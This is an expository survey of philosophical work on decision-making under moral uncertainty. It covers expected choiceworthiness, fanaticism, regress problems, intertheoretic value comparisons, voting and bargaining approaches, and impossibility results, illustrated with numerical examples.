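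Bykvist illustrates the idea with Julia, who is deciding whether to speed around a blind corner on her way to work. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that someone is crossing the road.

| | Someone is crossing (0.2) | No one is crossing (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | −20 | 15 |
| Don't speed | 10 | 10 |

Speeding has an expected value of 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 15 = 8, and driving slowly has a value of 10. Julia should slow down, although speeding would probably turn out better. Bykvist thinks the same kind of trade-off is reasonable when the uncertainty is moral, since both cases are about what is rational given a person's beliefs and preferences. Someone who thinks human well-being probably matters more than animal well-being should still oppose very painful experiments to cure a minor human illness if the experiments would severely harm enough animals.

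MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to speak of the chances that a moral claim is true, even though moral claims, unlike claims about traffic, are necessarily true or necessarily false. They compare moral claims to mathematical ones, which are also necessarily true or false. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

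They also describe a woman who is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of doubt required different treatment, she might have good reason to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she has before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. This case is probably their best argument for the analogy.

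The argument supports the standard expected-value formula only if that formula is right for empirical uncertainty. Some decision theorists think a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if they are right, the rule for moral uncertainty should change in the same way.

### Nissan-Rozen's objection

In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) presents a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a larger family of similar rules. He suggests that these rules fail because they rest on the false assumption that moral value can be meaningfully compared across theories. MacAskill and colleagues read the argument as an attempt to show that nobody can plausibly account for both moral and empirical uncertainty at once.

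Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, show that "maximise expected value" can mean several things when a person faces both empirical and normative uncertainty, and that the different versions can recommend different decisions. The standard version takes the value each theory assigns to a gamble as a whole, then averages these values, weighted by the person's credence in each theory.

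In an invented example, a gamble offers an even chance of outcomes worth 100 and 0, and the alternative is a sure 45. The gamble is worth 50 on a risk-neutral theory and 35 on a risk-averse one. For someone with equal credence in both, the standard version values the gamble at 42.5 and recommends the sure 45. But each outcome has the same value on both theories, and averaging those values instead gives 50, which favours the gamble.

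MacAskill and colleagues reply briefly to Nissan-Rozen that someone unsure how risk-averse they morally ought to be should reject what he calls Standard Dominance, a principle his argument depends on. This is reasonable, since a person who takes a risk-averse theory seriously has some reason to think that a gamble can be worth less than its outcomes suggest. But the reply doesn't address his diagnosis that comparisons between theories are meaningless. If he is right about that, the rule fails even without the counterexample.

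### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

In the museum case, a credence just above one ninth was enough because the stakes on Mill's view were eight times as high. Higher stakes can make up for much lower credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.999 in a theory that favours one option by 1 point, and 0.001 in a theory that favours another by 10,000 points. Multiplying points by credence gives about 1 for the first option and 10 for the second, so the second is chosen. With no limit on the stakes, an outlandish theory can determine what a person should do however little they believe it. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*.

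Weatherson is suspicious of arguments, like Pascal's wager, on which people must act on a view as soon as they admit that it might be true. MacAskill and colleagues share the suspicion but think that careful use of the rule often avoids the problem. Their example is Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. They estimate that saving a child's life cost about $3,200 at the time of writing. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to pay that much for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but would be less sure if the chance were one in a hundred. This suggests that the stakes are at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as high. Someone with a 10% credence in Singer's view should therefore give, while someone with a credence below 1% may not have to.

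This helps only when the stakes are moderate. For extreme cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard remedies, both with serious problems. One is to ignore very small probabilities, but any cut-off seems arbitrary, and repeatedly ignoring small risks can add up to accepting a large one. The other is to put an upper limit on utility, but saving one person's life doesn't seem to matter less because you have already saved others. Near the limit, this also requires extreme caution. For some number of lives, a chance p of saving that many would be better than a chance of 0.99p of saving any larger number.

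There are also arguments for accepting fanaticism. Suppose you can either benefit one person chosen at random from a very large group, or take a tiny chance of benefiting everyone in it by slightly more. If the chance of success equals each person's chance of being chosen, every member of the group has better prospects under the second option. But choosing it means giving up a certain benefit to one person for a gamble that will almost certainly benefit no one.

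Bykvist's answer is more modest. He admits that maximising expected value gives odd results when someone has a tiny credence that brushing their teeth will cause an enormous disaster. But he argues that one can reject the rule there and still accept its verdict about Julia, and therefore about moral choices with a similar structure. The full justification must then be more complex than "always maximise". This seems right, because the toothbrush case involves only empirical uncertainty and so gives no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. His answer leaves unclear, though, which cases are ordinary enough for the rule to apply.

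### Uncertainty about the rules themselves

A person can also be unsure which of these rules is correct. She might be torn between My Favourite Theory, under which she should go to the spa, and maximising expected choiceworthiness, under which she should go to the museum. She seems to need a further rule to resolve this doubt, but she could be unsure about that rule too, and so on without end. Weatherson suggests that this regress is fatal to the whole project of finding such rules.

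MacAskill and colleagues reply that even if a person could be uncertain at any given level, it doesn't follow that they could be uncertain at every level at once. People have limited minds, and most would struggle even to understand what uncertainty at the fourth level means. They suggest stopping the regress by going up the levels until you reach a theory you are not uncertain about, and following that one. They also point out that anyone who believes in rational choice faces a similar problem, since people can doubt theories of rationality too.

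Under their proposal, a person may count as "not uncertain" about a higher-level theory simply because she has never considered it, yet she is still supposed to follow it. It is hard to see how such a theory could guide her. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their approach imposes some requirements on people regardless of what they believe, but argue that every approach must. Even the rule "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" applies to people who reject it. This is a good reply to the charge that their view is specially flawed, but it lets externalists ask why the requirements of morality itself shouldn't also hold regardless of belief.

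Other replies try to make the regress less damaging. Sepielli argued in 2014 that taking more of one's uncertainty into account may be more rational than taking less, even if nobody can account for all of it. Trammell showed in 2021 that, under fairly strong assumptions, the competing rules come to agree on how to rank the options as one moves up the levels. A person could then be certain what to do while still doubting which rule is right, but it isn't clear how often people's doubts satisfy those assumptions.

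## Comparing what is at stake on different moral theories

In Bykvist's example, the museum beats the spa if a point on Mill's hedonism is worth as much as a point on quantitative hedonism. Neither theory guarantees this equality. The table below multiplies quantitative hedonism's scores by ten and adds a third option, an afternoon at home without pleasure, which scores 0 on both theories.

| | Mill's hedonism (credence 0.4) | Quantitative hedonism (credence 0.6) | Quantitative hedonism, rescaled |
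|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Spa | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rescaled numbers keep the options in the same order, and the gap between museum and home is still four times the gap between spa and museum, so they describe quantitative hedonism just as well. But the museum's expected choiceworthiness is now 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28, and the spa's is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 50 = 30.8, so the rule selects the spa. Any multiplier above about 5.3 has this effect.

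Scores like these form an *interval scale*, on which only the order of the options and the ratios between differences have meaning. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, have different zeros and units, but if one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Similarly, if the numbers CW(A) represent a theory, so do the numbers a × CW(A) + b, for any positive a and any b. Adding b to one theory's scores changes every option's expected choiceworthiness by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the options rank, but multiplying one theory's scores by a can change the ranking.

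The usual way to derive such a scale is from a theory's ranking of gambles. Option B lies halfway between A and C if B is as choiceworthy as an even chance of A or C. This fixes the ratios between differences in choiceworthiness within one theory but gives no unit for comparing it with another. An intertheoretic comparison requires only one exchange rate for each pair of theories. Once we know how a single difference on one theory compares in size with a single difference on the other, we can compare all their other differences too.

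### The sceptical case

Makins distinguishes two reasons to think there is no such exchange rate. The first is that different theories may have different conceptions of choiceworthiness, with no third theory to convert between them. Makins calls this the Reference Problem and cites Gracely, among others, for it. The second is the Scale Problem, which arises even between closely related theories. The rescaling above is an example of it.

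In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), Hedden illustrates the Scale Problem with two views on which only happiness matters. On Totalism, the best world has the most total happiness, and on Averagism it has the highest average happiness. Suppose a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness, from x to x/2. If we score Totalism by total happiness and Averagism by average happiness, the policy gains 24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion x on Totalism and loses x/2 on Averagism. The agent should then adopt the policy unless her odds in favour of Averagism are better than 12 billion to one, which Hedden thinks is crazy.

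Multiplying Averagism's scores by 12 billion would make the two sides equal in this case. With equal credence in the two theories, Averagism would then prevail if the policy led to fewer than 24 billion people, and Totalism if it led to more. But neither theory provides a reason to put the crossover there.

The lopsided odds are less of a problem than the arbitrary crossover. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this possibility was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad if Teller was right. Likewise, the stakes can be much higher on one moral theory than on another. They also report that Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept the lopsided result. But this doesn't determine where the crossover belongs.

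Jacob Ross suggested inferring the stakes from judgements about what a person should do. If it is appropriate for Kate to give to charity with a 20% credence in Singer's view and 80% in common-sense morality, the stakes must be at least four times as high on Singer's view as on common-sense morality. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the explanation, since we think Kate should give because we already think more is at stake if Singer is right.

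In his later essay, Bykvist takes a middle position. He thinks a comparison between utilitarianism and Kantianism seems impossible, because they use radically different notions of value. But someone unsure whether pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences makes a life go well uses a single notion of value, goodness for individuals, and is unsure only about what has it. Bykvist thinks it makes sense to say that pleasure is worth more on hedonism than on the preference view, where it is neutral in itself. No comparison is needed when one option dominates, as the vegetarian dish did in the restaurant example.

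A shared notion of value doesn't settle the unit. Both theories in the museum example are about goodness for individuals, and rescaling one of them still reversed the verdict. Bykvist may also be too pessimistic about comparing distant theories. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), Tarsney imagines someone torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism who could push an innocent person in front of a trolley, saving another innocent person and preventing $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. On utilitarianism, the two lives cancel out, so only the damage to the car matters. The killing seems clearly more wrong on Kantianism than saving the car is good on utilitarianism.

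### Common ground between theories

If two theories agree about something, we could use that to set a common unit for comparing them. Sepielli's 2009 method does this when two theories give the same ratio between the differences in value among three options. It then treats each difference as the same size on both theories.

MacAskill and colleagues show that Sepielli's method produces contradictory exchange rates. They compare utilitarianism with a form of prioritarianism on which the value of a life is the square root of its length in years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if saved. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, so Sepielli's method equates the value of saving one girl on the two theories. This value is 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian point equals nine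 utilitarian points. If Annie and Betty are both 64, the utilitarian value is still 9, but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian point equals about 17 utilitarian points. Sepielli gave up the proposal because of this problem.

Tarsney looks for agreement in what the theories are about. Clara is certain that she should produce as much value as possible and that pleasure has value, but doesn't know whether beauty has value too. A *hedon* is a unit of pleasure, and an *aestheton* is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty has value. If Clara's credence that only pleasure matters is p, then:

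expected value = hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

For example, if p is 0.4, an option that produces 5 hedons and 10 aesthetons is worth 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11, which beats an option that produces 10 hedons and no beauty. This calculation works because Clara has no doubt about what a hedon is worth. Tarsney admits that she might doubt this. For instance, she might accept the pleasure-only view only as part of a robust moral realism, and the broader view only if morality depends on human attitudes.

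Theories can also disagree about what we would like to hold fixed. Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a view on which benefits to people below some threshold of well-being count twice as much as benefits to people above it. Either the badly off count for more on this view than on utilitarianism, or the well off count for less. Tarsney thinks the reasons behind the view will often settle which is true. For example, if deprivation is bad beyond the suffering it causes, the badly off count for more. Without such reasons, Simone can still assume that a benefit to the badly off is worth between one and two times as much on this view as on utilitarianism.

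The same kind of bracketing works well for the museum. The spa's pleasures might be worth as much on Mill's view as on quantitative hedonism, with higher pleasures worth more. The museum would then score 25 and the spa 5 on Mill's view. Or the museum's pleasures might be worth the same on both views, with lower pleasures worth less on Mill's, which would give scores of 4 and 0.8. At a credence of 0.4 in Mill's view, the museum has the higher expected value in both cases, by 12.4 to 5 in the first and by 4 to 3.32 in the second. The tenfold rescaling lies well outside the range between these two cases.

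MacAskill and colleagues complain that Tarsney assumes comparisons instead of explaining them. The complaint is fair if we want a general theory of comparisons, but Tarsney aims only to show that some are possible. Values can also be incomparable within a single theory, or when choosing home decor, and nobody concludes that we should never weigh one thing against another. Tarsney suggests that people may have to weigh theories within groups that share enough content and make a best guess between groups. Someone torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism would still be left with something like My Favourite Theory.

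### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues want to explain what makes comparisons true. They describe Sophie, who used to think that the well-being of her family and friends mattered more than that of strangers, and now thinks that everyone's well-being matters equally. She might have decided that personal relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she had thought. Or she might have come to regard everyone as kin, so strangers matter more. Both views rank all options and gambles the same way, but more is at stake on the kinship view, which MacAskill and colleagues call an *amplified* version of the other.

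If Sophie can coherently wonder which view is true, there is more to a moral theory than a ranking, and the argument from arbitrary units fails. MacAskill and colleagues explain the difference between the views by comparing choiceworthiness to mass. Some philosophers hold that an object's mass is a property of that object, not just a matter of how it compares with other objects. On this view, the world would be different if everything in it were twice as massive. Similarly, an option might have a definite amount of choiceworthiness, on a scale shared by all theories.

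On this account, quantitative hedonism and the version with tenfold stakes are different theories, so a person can divide her credence between them. If she gives 0.5 to the original, 0.1 to the rescaled version and 0.4 to Mill's view, the museum has the higher expected value, 10 against 8.3 for the spa. If she instead gives 0.3 to each version of quantitative hedonism and keeps 0.4 in Mill's view, the spa has the higher expected value, 17.3 against 17.2.

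It is much less clear how she should divide it. MacAskill and colleagues recommend using intuition and argument, the usual methods of ethics. For example, they think it would be implausible to accept a version of prioritarianism on which a healthy year for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. This excludes the extremes but doesn't help anyone choose between 0.1 and 0.3.

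The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how we could have evidence for one of two theories over the other if both rank everything in the same way. Sophie's case suggests a partial answer. If she changed her mind because impartial utilitarianism is simpler, she has reason to think that relationships add no value. If she was struck by how arbitrary it is whom she is related to, she has reason to accept the kinship view. But this answer relies on the view she started from, and it is hard to see what would play that role when we compare utilitarianism with Kantianism.

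The account also depends on a controversial view of what choiceworthiness is. MacAskill and colleagues concede that theories conditional on a different view may remain incomparable.

Jennifer Carr's "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020) takes a related approach, on which a person can be unsure how valuable each option is without dividing her credence among complete theories, and can then choose the option with the highest expected value. Aboodi replies in "Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison" (2022) that the problem of justifying comparisons doesn't depend on whether the uncertainty is about theories. This seems right, since someone unsure how much a fish's suffering matters still needs a reason to put one number on it rather than another.

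### Giving each theory an equal say

Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. He compared this to counting votes equally however strongly the voters feel. In a choice between the museum and the spa, the better option on each theory then scores 1 and the other scores 0. The museum's expected score is 0.4 and the spa's is 0.6, the same as the credences. This happens in any choice between two options, so the method ignores the difference in stakes that was the reason for moving beyond My Favourite Theory. The method also fails in Gustafsson's case of the new paper, since it selects the risky option whichever theory the paper supports.

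Adding the afternoon at home changes the result, even though it is the worst option on both theories. The scores for the museum, spa and home become 1, 0.2 and 0 on Mill's theory, and 0.8, 1 and 0 on quantitative hedonism. The museum now comes out ahead, by 0.88 to 0.68. Sepielli pointed out in 2013 that, because the exchange rate changes from one decision to the next, Lockhart's method can also lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than an available alternative. Equalising the range across all possible options would keep the rate fixed, but classical utilitarianism has no best or worst possible option, and so no range to equalise.

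In 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead proposed equalising the *variance*, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. This can work for some theories without a best or worst option. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are infinitely many possible options, so the variance depends on how much weight each gets in the average, and there is no obvious non-arbitrary way to choose the weights.

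Such methods also distort comparisons that seem obvious. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures and values an animal's life at half a human's. A world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves its value at 100 on the first theory and raises it to 500 on the second. If an empty world is worth 0 and we equalise the theories' ranges, the second theory's 500 shrinks to 100 and the value it gives the 100 humans shrinks to 20. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as she had thought. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use variance only as a fair voting procedure for theories whose stakes can't be compared, not as a measure of the stakes.

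### Theories that only rank options

Many moral views don't provide an interval scale. Common-sense morality ranks some wrongs as worse than others, usually without saying how much worse. Makins gives the Ten Commandments as a more extreme case, which forbid and require things without ranking the options. Hedden adds that a single scale of value can't represent the difference between acts beyond the call of duty and merely permissible ones. Expected choiceworthiness is undefined for anyone with some credence in a theory that lacks the necessary numbers.

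For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a voting method called the Borda Rule. In a simple version, an option gets one point from a theory for each alternative it beats, and we weight the points by our credence in that theory. If the options are the museum, the spa and home, the museum gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 and the spa gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The spa wins because the rankings don't include how much more is at stake on Mill's view.

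The result also depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose we add a concert that is slightly worse than the museum on both theories. It is better than the spa on Mill's theory but worse on quantitative hedonism. The museum now wins by 2.4 to 2.2, although there is no reason on either theory to choose the concert over the museum.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer a points system to majority voting between pairs of options, partly because points can be combined with scores from other theories. A person can then weigh, in a single step, both theories that only rank options and theories that have interval scales.

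Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* instead proposes allowing choiceworthiness to be imprecise. A theory can then be represented by many sets of numbers. In the limiting case, a theory that only ranks options can be represented by any numbers in the right order. This approach captures the judgement that one wrong is much worse than another, which is more informative than a ranking but less precise than an exact comparison. Carr acknowledges that the natural ways of extending decision theory to imprecise values seem to treat as real some parts of the model that correspond to nothing in morality.

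### Desires, bargaining and an impossibility result

In the 2025 paper in *Ergo*, Makins avoids both the problem of missing numbers and the need for exchange rates by measuring how much the agent would desire an option supposing a theory were true, rather than how much value the option has on that theory. These desires all belong to one person, so they already share a scale. She can also form them about a rule like "never lie", which has no numbers attached.

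Makins's example is a lottery winner with a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view and 0.6 in a view that favours family. Giving to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 on the impartial view and 40 on the other, while giving to family is worth 10 and 60. The charity has an expected choiceworthiness of 424, against 40 for the family. But suppose the winner would desire the charity donation only to degree 30 if the impartial view were true, and that her other desires match the scores above. If we weigh her desires instead of choiceworthiness, giving to family scores 40 and giving to the charity scores 36. Enormous stakes on one theory then can't determine her choice unless she would have equally strong desires if that theory were true.

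Richard Bradley objects that when we suppose something is true, we evaluate options from the standpoint of that supposition, so we can't compare evaluations made under different suppositions. Makins answers that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we find a trip to the beach attractive if it's sunny and unattractive if it rains.

A more serious drawback is that the proposal is least helpful to people who care most about morality. A fully conscientious person wants the strength of her desires to match what is at stake on each theory, so she still has to know how the stakes compare. Makins intends the proposal to explain how people can best satisfy their preferences, and accepts that those preferences may be open to moral criticism. Bykvist and his co-authors ask a different question, about morally conscientious agents.

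Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, instead treat a decision as a negotiation among the theories. They start from the idea of dividing resources among theories in proportion to one's credence in each. They argue that bargaining avoids intertheoretic comparisons and the problem of fanaticism.

Bargaining could avoid comparing what is at stake on different moral theories. In John Nash's bargaining solution, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying one party's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the chosen outcome stays the same. But defenders of a bargaining rule that avoids comparisons still have to answer Gustafsson's argument about future moral learning.

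Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, presents impossibility results that go further than the Scale Problem. Côté argues that on reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined, and that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. If so, replacing expected choiceworthiness with voting or bargaining would not avoid such results. Defenders of these methods would have to reject Côté's definitions or argue that the pathological results are tolerable.
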